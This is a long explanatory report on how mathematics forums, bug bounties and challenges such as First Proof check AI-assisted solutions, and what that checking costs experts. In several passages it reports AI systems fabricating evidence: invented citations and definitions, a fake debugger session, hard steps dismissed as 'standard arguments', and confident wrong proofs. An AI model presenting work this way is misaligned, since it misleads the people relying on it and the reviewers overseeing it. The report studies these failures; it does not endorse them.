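# How open problem-solving communities check AI-assisted claims

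## What does it take to check a claimed solution, and what did AI change?

Open problem-solving communities are groups, mostly online, in which almost anyone may announce a solution to a problem and other members decide whether to accept it. Some work on unsolved mathematics, some look for security faults in software, and others hack or solve puzzles for sport. A claim is a statement that someone has solved a problem or found a fault. Since about 2025, many claims have been AI-assisted, meaning that an AI system found, argued or wrote some or all of the work, regardless of who submitted it. Such a claim can take minutes to produce. The time needed to check it depends on the kind of problem, and for some problems members can't settle whether a claim is right, however long they spend.

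### Four kinds of community

People use mathematics forums to collect open problems and discuss attempts to solve them. The most important one for AI is erdosproblems.com, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom started in 2023 to track the questions that Paul Erdős, a prolific Hungarian mathematician, posed in his papers and letters. The site listed 565 solved and 652 open problems in the second half of 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Visitors have been able to comment on each problem since August 2025. A solution there is a proof or a counterexample that other mathematicians accept.

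A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting genuine security faults. A solution here is a fault that the maintainers confirm and that an attacker could use. Maintainers are the people responsible for a software project, and they are often volunteers. They start with triage, which separates the reports worth investigating from the rest. The best-documented case is curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, which ran a bounty from 2019 until early 2026. According to curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, reports filed through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, reach "a handful of selected and trusted people". Reporters may instead submit faults below high severity directly on the code-hosting site GitHub, where anyone can read them. Curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that by July 2025 the bounty had paid a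 little over $90,000 for 81 genuine faults.

In each task of a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), players must decrypt, take apart or break into a system to find a secret string, the flag, according to EPFL (2026), the Swiss university that hosts LakeCTF. A team that finds the flag sends it to a server, which awards the points. Researchers increasingly use these contests to measure AI systems because success is clear-cut, as Tang, Janis and colleagues noted in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026).

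Puzzle solvers are a more mixed group. The Tech (2026) reported that over 5,000 people in about 280 teams took part in the January 2026 MIT Mystery Hunt, and that the winners needed about 50 hours for some 230 puzzles. The puzzle writers know the answers to those puzzles. The artist Jim Sanborn likewise knows the answers to the four coded passages on Kryptos, his sculpture at CIA headquarters. Solvers failed for decades to decode the last passage, a 97-letter text known as K4. Nobody knows how to read the script of the Voynich manuscript, an old illustrated book.

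### Ways of checking, from least judgement to most

The easiest check is to compare an answer with a stored one. Under Puzzle University's *University Policies*, the rules of an online puzzle hunt, the checker strips out everything except the letters A to Z, compares what remains, and allows five guesses per puzzle, with a new one every 15 minutes. The author made all the human judgements earlier, when fixing the answer. For K4, Paradigm's *Project Kryptos* describes a verifier that protects Sanborn's solution with one-way cryptographic functions and secure hardware, so that it can confirm a correct submission without showing anyone the text.

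To check a reported software fault, a maintainer needs a reproducer, or proof of concept, which is a program or list of steps that makes the fault happen again. If the maintainer runs it and curl crashes, the crash is real. The maintainer must still decide whether the reproducer tests the software fairly and whether an attacker could gain anything from the crash.

Software called a proof assistant checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Mathematicians in these communities mostly use Lean, which does this checking in a small trusted core called the kernel. The kernel cannot determine whether the formal statement, meaning the theorem as written in Lean and the definitions it uses, matches the original question. The Oxford computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg writes in *Mathematics and AI* (2026) that with a Lean certificate "a human need only check the translation", though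 she also points to a recent bug in the kernel itself. Fewer people can compare a formal statement with the original problem than can run a program, which counts against ranking formal proofs ahead of reproducers, even though a kernel leaves little doubt about the steps.

A proof in ordinary prose needs an expert to read it, so the supply of expert readers limits how many such proofs can be checked. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that the Erdős site already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them probably right, but that no expert has volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them. Some submitters have said they are not qualified to check the work themselves. Bloom told Quanta Magazine about papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI system had generated, checked and written up, and that no human had read or was going to read.

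The hardest claims to check are interpretations, such as proposed decipherments of the Voynich manuscript, that can't be compared with a known answer or tested by running a program. A reader can often show that a decipherment contradicts itself, but confirming one is much harder. The forum voynich.ninja therefore puts much of the burden of checking on the person posting. Its rules require members to understand what they post, take reasonable steps to verify it, and disclose how they used AI.

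One claim may go through several of these checks. In January 2026, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős Problem 728. Barreto had a second AI tool certify the proof's logic. People on the forum also checked whether the solution was new, and nobody could find an earlier one.

### What "verified" can mean

Someone who calls a solution verified may mean only that it is correct, but readers may also assume that it answers the question asked, that it is new, that a particular person or machine produced it, and that somebody understands it. A solution can meet any of these conditions and fail another.

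Relevance is the easiest property to lose without noticing. In November 2026, a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities, with reproducers. Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were real bugs with no security significance, three were not bugs, and one was backwards, in that the proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned of. Most of the reports described a real bug but overstated its importance.

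Mathematics has a similar problem. After an AI system produced a formal proof for Erdős Problem 124 in late 2025, Bloom wrote in a Lean community discussion thread (2025) that the proof was correct for a problem Erdős had asked "in at least one source". The qualification matters because Erdős sometimes stated problems unclearly, and Bloom has had to work out the most sensible version of each. Whether a formal statement matches the original question is called statement fidelity.

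Novelty depends on the existing literature, so checking the argument can't establish it. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333. He wrote that, to the best of his and Price's knowledge, it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had resolved fully autonomously and that no human had resolved before. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in a 1977 paper. Such earlier solutions are common. Quanta Magazine reported that when a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 problems that the site listed as open, it solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

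Communities differ in how much they care about who or what produced a solution. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* bans generative AI because the organisers find it "too good at solving CTF challenges", so a team that gets the right flag from a chatbot has broken the rules. By contrast, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) says of the tools behind curl's reports that "really, we don't care". Mathematicians need to know who produced a proof so they can assign credit. Anyone using the Erdős problems to measure AI needs to know how much help the system had, but a finished proof contains almost no trace of that help.

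A correct solution may not add to anyone's understanding. In July 2026 an AI-generated counterexample a few lines long disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Goldberg observes that anyone can check it, and that "it doesn't really teach us anything". That doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the conjecture holds. Under Tao's stricter standard for publication, authors who cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on a result should not publish it, even if a proof assistant has accepted every step. Both positions are reasonable, and they differ on what a solution is for rather than on whether this one is right.

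### Why polish used to count

Few readers ever checked everything. They looked first at how much care a claim seemed to show, which made some sense. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that an action can signal ability if it is easier for capable people than for others. A detailed fault report or a tidy proof was a weak signal of this kind, because a person who could write one had usually spent time on the problem and knew the vocabulary.

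The best measurements of what happened to that signal come from outside these communities. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on the platform Freelancer.com. Before language models spread, tailoring an application one standard deviation more closely to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After language models spread, employers gave tailoring far less weight, and it stopped predicting successful work. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform when it gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and employers relied more on work histories.

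In a study of 2.1 million preprints, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that more complex prose went with a higher chance of publication for papers written without AI, and with a lower chance for papers that used it. This doesn't establish that polish is a sign of bad work today, because the data end in June 2024, the method estimates AI use from abstracts, and the study cannot show cause. By April 2026, Stenberg reported, almost every security report to curl used AI to some degree and most were of very high quality, yet only about 16% described a real vulnerability, so signs of AI use could not separate those reports from the rest.

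People in these communities describe the same loss in terms of effort. Brockmeier's *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026) reports that Stenberg told the FOSDEM conference there was friction in making a security report before AI. His favourite example of the change is a May 2025 report of an HTTP/3 exploit, which included setup instructions, a proof of concept and debugger output. The function it named did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was fake. In *A conversation I had with ChatGPT*, a moderator of the Voynich forum complained that earlier theorists were mostly wrong too, but "at least they invested something of themselves in it". Now half an hour with a chatbot produces tables and documents that the poster may not understand. The submitter's confidence has also become a weaker sign that a solution is right. Sanborn told Wired, in an interview that Gizmodo reported, that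 people who tried Kryptos with AI were "totally convinced" they had cracked it.

Polish can also slow down a reader who intends to check everything. Tao points out that human authors leave signs of difficulty in a proof, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, that show a reader where to read more carefully. AI-written proofs often present hard and routine steps with equal ease.

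### Hours per genuine finding

The valid rate is the share of submitted claims that turn out to be right. Suppose that checking a report takes two hours and that the valid rate is 5%, about what curl saw in the first half of 2025. A hundred reports then take 200 hours and contain five real faults, so each real fault costs 40 hours of checking. At 16% the same 200 hours yield 16 faults, at 12.5 hours each. In general:

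**checking hours per valid finding = hours per check ÷ valid rate**

Two hours is a modest assumption. Stenberg wrote in 2025 that each report took three or four people 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. If 5% of reports are valid, reviewers spend 30 to 240 person-hours for every genuine vulnerability.

The formula uses the same checking time for right and wrong claims, but polish can make wrong ones slower to check. Suppose a maintainer could recognise a bad report in 15 minutes and spent the full two hours only on good ones. If 5% of reports are valid, there are 19 bad reports for each good one, so finding a real fault takes 2 + 19 × 0.25 = 6.75 hours. If the bad reports become convincing enough to need two hours each, the total rises to 40 hours, almost six times as much, at the same valid rate.

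Total checking time can rise even as the time spent per valid finding falls. curl averaged about two reports a week in the first half of 2025 and more than one a day by May 2026, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026). At two hours per report, checking would have gone from about four hours a week to at least 14, even though each hour now turns up more real faults. The time per valid finding also depends on what counts as valid. At the same rate, the 45 reports from Anthropic's scanner would take 18 hours per vulnerability but only about 2.2 hours per genuine defect of any kind.

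### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge the work of AI systems that exceed them at the task. The help might come from a proof assistant or from an AI reviewer, which is an AI system that looks for errors in a claim. Price already needs such help. By his own account he does not know enough mathematics to verify the proofs he obtains, so he asks a fresh copy of the chatbot to criticise each one and repeats this until the proof seems to hold. Then, with Barreto's help, he looks for mathematicians willing to read it. The communities are a natural test of such methods because nobody staged the claims. Submitters want money or credit, expert readers are short of time, and the truth often emerges later, when a maintainer confirms a fault or somebody finds an earlier paper, in one case from 1977. The test is imperfect because a person usually chooses which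 of the AI system's work to send to the checkers. The communities also differ in how much of the checking a machine can do, so oversight by a server can be compared with oversight by a few experts. The Voynich manuscript can't be used in this comparison, because without a known answer nobody can measure how often the checkers are right.

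## How do mathematicians check AI-assisted solutions in an open forum?

Visitors to the Erdős problems site post arguments under a problem, and other visitors read them if they want to. Nobody assigns referees. This worked well while posts were few and the people posting could defend what they had written. AI-assisted claims have added to the number of posts, and the people posting them can't always defend them. In 2026 a group of mathematicians recruited referees in advance instead, and their experience gives a rough idea of how much expert time the checking takes.

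### Pages, comments and statuses

Each problem has its own page, with a statement, a status such as open or solved, and a comment thread. According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom started the list for his own use because he found it hard to keep track of which problems people had solved and which they had forgotten. "Open" therefore means roughly that nobody has reported a solution to the site, though one may exist. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems went from open to solved. For some, the proof was already years old and someone had only rediscovered or verified it.

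"Solved" is a stronger label because it requires other mathematicians to accept the proof. But on *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a website that collects leading models' attempts at open problems, "solved" means only that a model produced output claiming a solution.

A thread from November 2025 shows the comments working well. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and almost completed a master's degree in mathematics a decade ago, posted progress on Problem 1102, which is about sets of integers with no repeated prime factors. He had not used AI. Later that day, Terence Tao replied that he had found a flaw. The two exchanged comments in quick succession until Tao wrote, "I see how your argument works now. Nice!" and accepted that the argument held.

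The check needed only one expert and a short conversation, but it depended on van Doorn understanding his argument well enough to answer Tao's objection. Someone who had copied the argument from a chatbot would have had to take the objection back to the chatbot, and Tao would then have had another unfamiliar argument to judge.

In *the-story-of-erdos-problem-1026* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat, a user suggested that Bloom add AI features to his site, including an agent to track and combine people's contributions. Bloom declined in December 2025. He had used ChatGPT to write the site's code, but he did not use AI to collect or transcribe the problems, and he wanted the site to stay a "purely human benchmark". He let visitors decide how to use AI to find solutions, which also leaves them to decide how much to check before they post.

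### Problem 333: a proof that came 48 years late

Barreto and Price, the two friends behind the Christmas Day claim, began running batches of Erdős problems through GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They noticed that the model made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make each problem seem easier than it was. These prompts led to the proof that Barreto posted for Problem 333, a question about sums of sets of integers that the site listed as open.

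When another user pointed to Erdős's 1977 paper, Barreto accepted the correction. He asked members to put more effort into searching the literature on problems marked as open, and called it "quite gut-wrenching" to have "fallen for this twice now".

One reader who knew the right reference caught an earlier solution that checking the proof's logic could not have revealed. Old solutions are easy to miss because few people ever cared about them. Howlett (2026) explained in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* that a solution to one of the more obscure Erdős problems is rarely worth submitting to a journal and rarely cited afterwards. Some authors did not know they had solved one. For example, Google's Gemini found that an offhand remark deep in a 1981 paper had settled Problem 1089.

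The models that produce redundant proofs are also very good at finding the earlier ones. Between October 2025 and February 2026, AI tools helped move about 100 problems to "solved", mostly through literature search. Howlett counted at least two cases in which a model had built an original, valid proof with little human input. Asking a model to look for earlier solutions before posting its proof is an easy precaution, though it can't guarantee that none exists.

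Professionals have made the same mistake as Barreto. In October 2025, an OpenAI researcher announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, then withdrew the claim when others pointed out that the model had found existing solutions. Grayzel recalls on Substack that for a while there were as many retractions as big claims.

### Problem 1196: experts sign the paper

Problem 1196 went much better. It asks about the possible size of primitive sets, collections of integers in which no number divides any other, such as 2, 5, 9 and 21. As usual, Price needed mathematicians to read what his chatbots had produced, and this time the readers became co-authors. In May 2026, Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford and several other mathematicians joined Price and Barreto in publishing a paper that resolved the problem.

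Co-authorship probably explains part of why this worked. Someone who spends a week confirming a stranger's proof in a comment thread gets little for it, while a co-author gets a paper and has a strong reason to read carefully, because their reputation depends on the result. But experts will only become co-authors if they want their names on the result. Quanta Magazine describes 1196 as one of the pair's more significant results, and most AI-assisted solutions to minor problems would not attract the same team. The proof was also correct, so the case doesn't show how well these readers would have detected a subtle error.

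Van Doorn also makes checking easier for readers by doing much of the work before he posts. He now uses AI heavily and says that many of his recent papers "should be mostly credited to AI". When a model gives him an idea, he tries to understand, simplify and generalise it, and he finds the resulting proofs easier to read than ChatGPT's. A reader who objects to one of these proofs can still get an answer from a person who understands it.

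### Long papers and missing readers

Many submitters can't do what van Doorn does. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that many people now using AI on these problems lack the mathematical background to verify what it produces. They move fast and ask the AI to check its own work, and the paper "grows and grows". This is how the site got the 100- to 200-page papers that nobody has read.

When everyone on the forum ignores a posted proof, nobody finds its errors or confirms that it is correct. This may do little harm if the proof is wrong, but a correct proof is wasted, because the site still lists the problem as open even though the answer is in a comment thread.

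Marco Trombetti, a mathematics professor in Naples, has posted AI-generated papers that claim to solve problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a well-known collection of open problems in group theory. He writes in *ProofForum* that he has not checked every detail, and that this is partly the point of the experiment (Trombetti 2026). Somebody may find that a proof is correct, wrong, or already known. Until somebody checks, a careful reader can conclude only that an AI system has produced an argument.

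Some of the best-qualified readers have become less involved. Noga Alon of Princeton, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has given them up because he sees no point in working on them now that AI can solve them. Tao has stepped away from the community to focus on getting work done. Alon's loss of interest is unrelated to the burden of checking, but it still matters for checking because people working on a problem tend to know its literature and where the difficulty lies, and are likely to read a new proof out of curiosity.

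AI companies have also hired some of these people. Mehtaab Sawhney, who used ChatGPT to find a forgotten solution to Problem 339, took leave from Columbia to work for OpenAI. The number theorist Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI too on the day he received the Fields Medal. They can still check proofs, but they are no longer independent of the companies that make many of the claims.

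### First Proof, first batch: a week of confident answers

First Proof began as an informal experiment by eleven mathematicians. On 5 February 2026 they published ten problems from their own research and gave the public about a week to solve them with AI. Each problem was a lemma (a minor theorem used to prove a larger one) that its author had proved in at most five pages but not published. The organisers kept their solutions encrypted until 14 February. Lauren Williams of Harvard and her co-author had taken longer than the time limit to solve their own problem, so people were unlikely to solve the problems in time without AI.

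By Monday, four days into the First Proof challenge, claimed solutions had filled the organisers' inboxes and social media pages. Hundreds of people joined a Discord server for the challenge, many with proofs they couldn't assess. Williams told Howlett that AI is "going to write something and sound confident about it". Howlett reported that the First Proof team had to check every submission. Daniel Litt, a Toronto mathematician who looked over many of the proofs, thought a few might be correct but saw "a huge amount of garbage".

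The organisers' own tests went about as badly. Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that the models the organisers tried produced confident proofs of all ten problems, but only two were correct. One of the two was nearly identical to an existing proof. For another problem, an archived copy of its author's website contained a sketch of the solution, but the models still failed to fill in the gaps.

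OpenAI had worked on the problems for a week with feedback from human experts. Its chief scientist said six of its ten solutions had a high chance of being correct. That same day, mathematicians pointed to a possible hole in at least one of the six. By early March, the company believed at least five were right, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026).

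There is still no exact tally of the problems solved. The Harvard Mathematics Department later said that all the entrants together had solved "at least six of 10", and that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet. The first batch had no formal grading, only a message board where mathematicians could discuss the submissions. It was also hard to tell how much of the work the AI systems had done, since some entrants had guided their models through long conversations. That uncertainty doesn't affect whether a proof is right, but it makes the result much less useful as a measure of what AI can do.

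### Later batches: referees with a deadline

For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran every system themselves and recruited 30 specialists to grade the results. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that four AI systems had 24 hours to answer ten new problems, in at most 12 pages each, without human help. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and combine its answers. One system produced no solution to one problem, which left 39 solutions to grade. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it.

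The editors then rated every solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. The boundary between minor and major revisions mattered most because it separated a pass from a fail. Referees could count a gap in a proof as minor only if they judged that a specialist could repair it so reliably that nobody would need to review the repair.

Five solutions were essentially flawless, 12 needed minor revisions, three needed major revisions, and the editors rejected 19. That makes 17 of the 39 solutions valid, or 44%. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. The best system, an academic harness called ProofCouncil, produced passing solutions to six. It might well have passed a seventh if errors on OpenAI's end had not stopped it from answering, which fits the "six or seven" in Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on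 its hardest math test yet*.

The referees found that the AI systems often handled routine steps in meticulous detail and rushed through the hardest ones, saying that a key claim followed from "standard arguments" or citing papers that did not contain it. Some of the failures were blatant once a specialist looked:

- On a geometry problem by Larry Guth of MIT, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem from one of Guth's own papers that was essentially the statement it had to prove. The paper contains no such theorem. All three referees noticed.
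- On a problem about von Neumann algebras, a Princeton harness invented a wrong definition of the central concept and supported it with a paper that predates the concept in that setting.

Other errors were much harder to see. In a problem about a random differential equation, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a real result but overstated it, claiming that a property held everywhere when the result establishes it only *almost* everywhere, meaning outside a set of negligible size. Closing that gap was the whole difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues comment that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate. Proofs like this worry people about open forums because a well-read amateur could read one, recognise the standard techniques and approve it.

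Even specialists had trouble checking a solution to a problem about matroids, which are abstract models of independence, because it relied on a supposedly known fact that was not in the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof. They debated whether the solution deserved rejection or major revisions, and the editors rejected it.

A solution could pass even if a journal would have rejected it. Three systems solved a problem from Richard Schwartz of Brown University by adapting his earlier proof of a related result, but two of them did not cite his paper. One of those two followed parts of the proof line by line and used the same labels. Referees thought this would probably have got a human submission rejected immediately. The solutions still passed because the organisers had told referees to rate any correct and comprehensible proof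 as "minor revisions" or better, however bad its citations.

The refereeing was quick but took a lot of work. The referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June, grading ended on 8 June, and the results came out on 10 June. If all 30 referees worked both days of the meeting, they spent 60 working days on 39 solutions, or about 1.5 days per solution and 3.5 days per passing solution, not counting the editors' time. By comparison, the ten solutions from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117 to generate, about $12 each.

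The referees also had advantages that readers on the Erdős site lack. A human solution to every problem already existed, the AI solutions were short, and a colleague in the same field was in the room to answer questions. At the referees' pace per page, checking a 150-page paper would take about 19 working days, even assuming that every First Proof solution filled its 12 pages. Few people would probably spend a month checking a paper that its submitter hasn't read.

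The third batch followed in October. First Proof (2026) tested five systems, and about 30 reviewers again met for two days. A new rule gave wrong answers negative scores, so that leaving a problem blank would score better than answering it wrongly. Anthropic's entry left some problems blank, as the score chart in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) shows. An entry built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, gave answers with major errors every time.

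| Batch | Who ran the AI systems | Who checked the solutions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Participants | Organisers and volunteers, informally | At least 6 of 10 problems solved by all entrants together |
| June 2026 | First Proof | 30 referees | 7 of 10 problems solved by at least one system; best system 6 |
| October 2026 | First Proof | About 30 reviewers | All 10 problems solved by at least one system; best system 9 |

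Between June and October, the AI systems got better and cheaper, but checking their solutions took about as much work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered seven of ten problems correctly, two more than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had in June, for a total of $36. This time reviewers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, and they judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions. When more solutions are correct, experts spend less time per correct proof, but they still have to find the three wrong answers among the ten.

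### What other forums allow

MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, tries to keep out all AI-generated mathematics. Under its policy as of October 2025 (*What is this site's policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence*), moderators will probably delete a post if they judge that AI produced its mathematical content, and they may suspend repeat offenders. Users may have AI polish their grammar, and the site strongly encourages them to disclose it. The policy's general principle is that people should post only mathematics they could produce themselves.

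MathOverflow's policy rests partly on the claim that AI can't consistently answer research-level questions. That was reasonable when the site adopted the policy, but it's hard to defend after the third batch of First Proof. The other reasons are still stronger. People who ask a question on MathOverflow want an answer that a human has vetted, and they could have asked a chatbot themselves. Even if a system is right seven times out of ten, its answers need vetting because the person asking usually can't tell which three are wrong. The policy is hard to enforce because moderators have to recognise AI-generated mathematics, and the outward signs of it are fading. A follow-up question like the one Tao asked van Doorn may be a better test than the style of the post.

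Members of the Lean community's chat care more about whether a post is on topic. In the thread where Bloom turned down AI features, the same user later posted links to papers about AI and mathematics. Oliver Nash asked for content relevant to Lean. Junyan Xu found only one mention of Lean across four links and asked, "Why are you wasting our time?" The user replied that one of the systems was based on Lean. Members can check a post's relevance in a minute or two, without working out who wrote it or whether its mathematics is right. This saves them time, but it doesn't keep out bad proofs that are on topic.

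Unlike MathOverflow, Trombetti's ProofForum invites AI-generated proofs. He describes it as something like GitHub for proofs, where people would post a result and others would find gaps, suggest repairs, point out earlier solutions or eventually certify the argument. A public store of attempts could also save researchers from paying for the same failed computation twice.

His main idea is to give visible credit for checking. He argues that a mathematician who turns a fifty-page AI proof into a clear five-page one has made a real intellectual contribution, and that the person who generates a result and the person who verifies it should not automatically get the same kind of credit. He has a point, since Quanta Magazine's account refers to the person who found the 1977 paper on Problem 333 only as "another user". But credit attracts readers only if hiring committees and colleagues value it,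 and the proposal does not guarantee that anyone will read a given proof.

In November 2026, MathHelm's scientific committee (2026) announced on Tao's blog another place to discuss AI-generated papers. The committee pointed to OpenAI's release of 722 AI-generated manuscripts on 6 October. At the rate of First Proof's second batch, refereeing them all would take about 1,100 working days, or more than seven weeks if all 30 referees worked full time.

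## Who checks a laboratory's results before they are announced?

An AI company that believes its model has solved an open problem can choose who checks the proof first. It can ask outside specialists to read the proof, have a proof assistant check each step, or publish it and wait for others to find any errors. OpenAI has tried all three since October 2025. The outcomes differed a lot, and two of the resulting disputes were about earlier work rather than whether the proofs were correct.

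### From critic to co-author

In October 2025, an OpenAI researcher announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Within days, Thomas Bloom, whose site listed the problems, publicly corrected the claim. Other people had already solved them, so asking Bloom before the announcement would have been a better check than refereeing the proofs.

In May 2026, OpenAI made a claim with much better support, that one of its unreleased models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Erdős posed this conjecture in 1946, and it concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026), and outside mathematicians published a companion paper with it. Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Math Proof Verification* reports that Bloom co-wrote the companion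 paper.

The disproof has held up. The GitHub user plby has posted a formal Lean proof of it in *Erdos90*. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, lists in a footnote five later papers that grew out of the result, one of them co-written by Bloom. Those papers count as some further checking, because mathematicians usually have to understand an argument to build on it.

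Few proofs can get this much attention. Assigning nine readers to each of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release would require more than 3,300 readings, many by people from the same small fields.

### Ten results with Lean certificates

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten more results. They included better bounds on how densely spheres can be packed, solutions to three Erdős problems, and a disputed disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns a link between groups and operator algebras. An internal version of the company's Astra model found the arguments. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model wrote a Lean certificate for each argument. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the results and mentioned no outside referees.

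Lean's kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so it provides some independent check even when one model both finds a proof and formalises it. In *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the Italian website noze reported that it had checked the ten main files for common loopholes and found no added axioms and no "sorry", the Lean keyword that lets an unproved step through. A human still needed to check that the Lean statements matched the original mathematical claims, but noze found that the results' review status was only "agent-reviewed".

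Within five days, experts were accusing OpenAI of research misconduct for not citing earlier work, according to Howlett's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, had quoted OpenAI as saying that the problems "have seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". No Lean certificate could support that claim, because it was about the literature. OpenAI's page now leaves the phrase out and calls them long-standing open problems.

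"Misconduct" is a strong word for a missing citation. Under US federal rules, it applies only to people who act intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and a model can reproduce a known idea without anyone at the company recognising it. But OpenAI has less of an excuse than an amateur would, because people there had helped prepare the manuscripts and the company's models had already proved very good at finding forgotten papers.

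Willison also objected that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. This didn't affect whether the proofs were right, but ten successes out of twelve attempts would mean something very different from ten out of a thousand.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

OpenAI announced its next results on 21 September, when it said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model it had begun training on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It gave few details, so other mathematicians couldn't check the results until 6 October, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems to GitHub.

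This time OpenAI said how many problems its model had tried: about 4,000. It reported results on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, reported that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372, which is about 6% of the problems tried, and solutions to special cases of another 27% of the 372. They also noted that OpenAI had given a success rate of 45% in an earlier announcement.

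The proofs were cheap to produce. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

Some results had been checked more thoroughly than others. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% came with a complete Lean proof, although by 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. For the others, OpenAI warned in its repository notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", a line the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*. Constantin reported that a mathematician who had worked on the Navier–Stokes equations doubted that OpenAI had checked everything properly.

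OpenAI made its first three withdrawals on 7 October, less than 24 hours after releasing the manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Those revisions patched proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and fixed an outdated citation. An OpenAI spokesperson called this an iterative process, like work on any other research manuscript, and said the company would withdraw papers it could not repair. Leech and colleagues agree that repairs are normal in research mathematics.

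Some of the manuscripts depend on others, so a single mistake can spread. One presents a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. That question, Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, had been open for decades. The proof is 62 pages long, and according to Leech and colleagues it relies on two other new results from the same release that nobody had confirmed. Even a reader who finds no mistake in the proof would need to check the other two papers to know whether the theorem is true.

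By 9 October, OpenAI had withdrawn or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. The share with faults is at least that high and probably well above it, since few people can have read much of the collection in three days. GPT-6 Astra got three of ten First Proof problems wrong, but that isn't a better estimate, because other people chose those problems, while OpenAI could select what to release from about 4,000 attempts. OpenAI has said that it will add Lean proofs as it obtains them and keep every earlier version public. The share of manuscripts with complete Lean proofs should therefore rise, and readers will be able to see which arguments changed.

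### A panel of cryptographers

Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography, published on 30 November 2026, needed a different sort of check. Lattice cryptography is meant to protect data against attacks by quantum computers, and one of the company's four papers described a new attack on certain versions of it. The proofs came with machine checks in Lean, but these couldn't show whether the encryption that governments and companies were adopting was still safe, which was mainly what they wanted to know.

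The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, responded at once. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack does not break the two main US standards. The group expected the attack to improve and advised people to continue moving to encryption that resists quantum computers. Three days later NIST, the US standards agency, said that it had also assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Pure mathematics has no similar panel ready to respond, and correcting a mistaken theorem about abelian varieties is much less urgent.

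| Announcement | Claim | Checks beforehand | What followed | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, OpenAI | Ten open Erdős problems solved | No known outside check | Bloom pointed out that the solutions already existed | Within days |
| May 2026, OpenAI | Unit distance conjecture disproved | Nine outside mathematicians | Five papers grew out of the result | By August |
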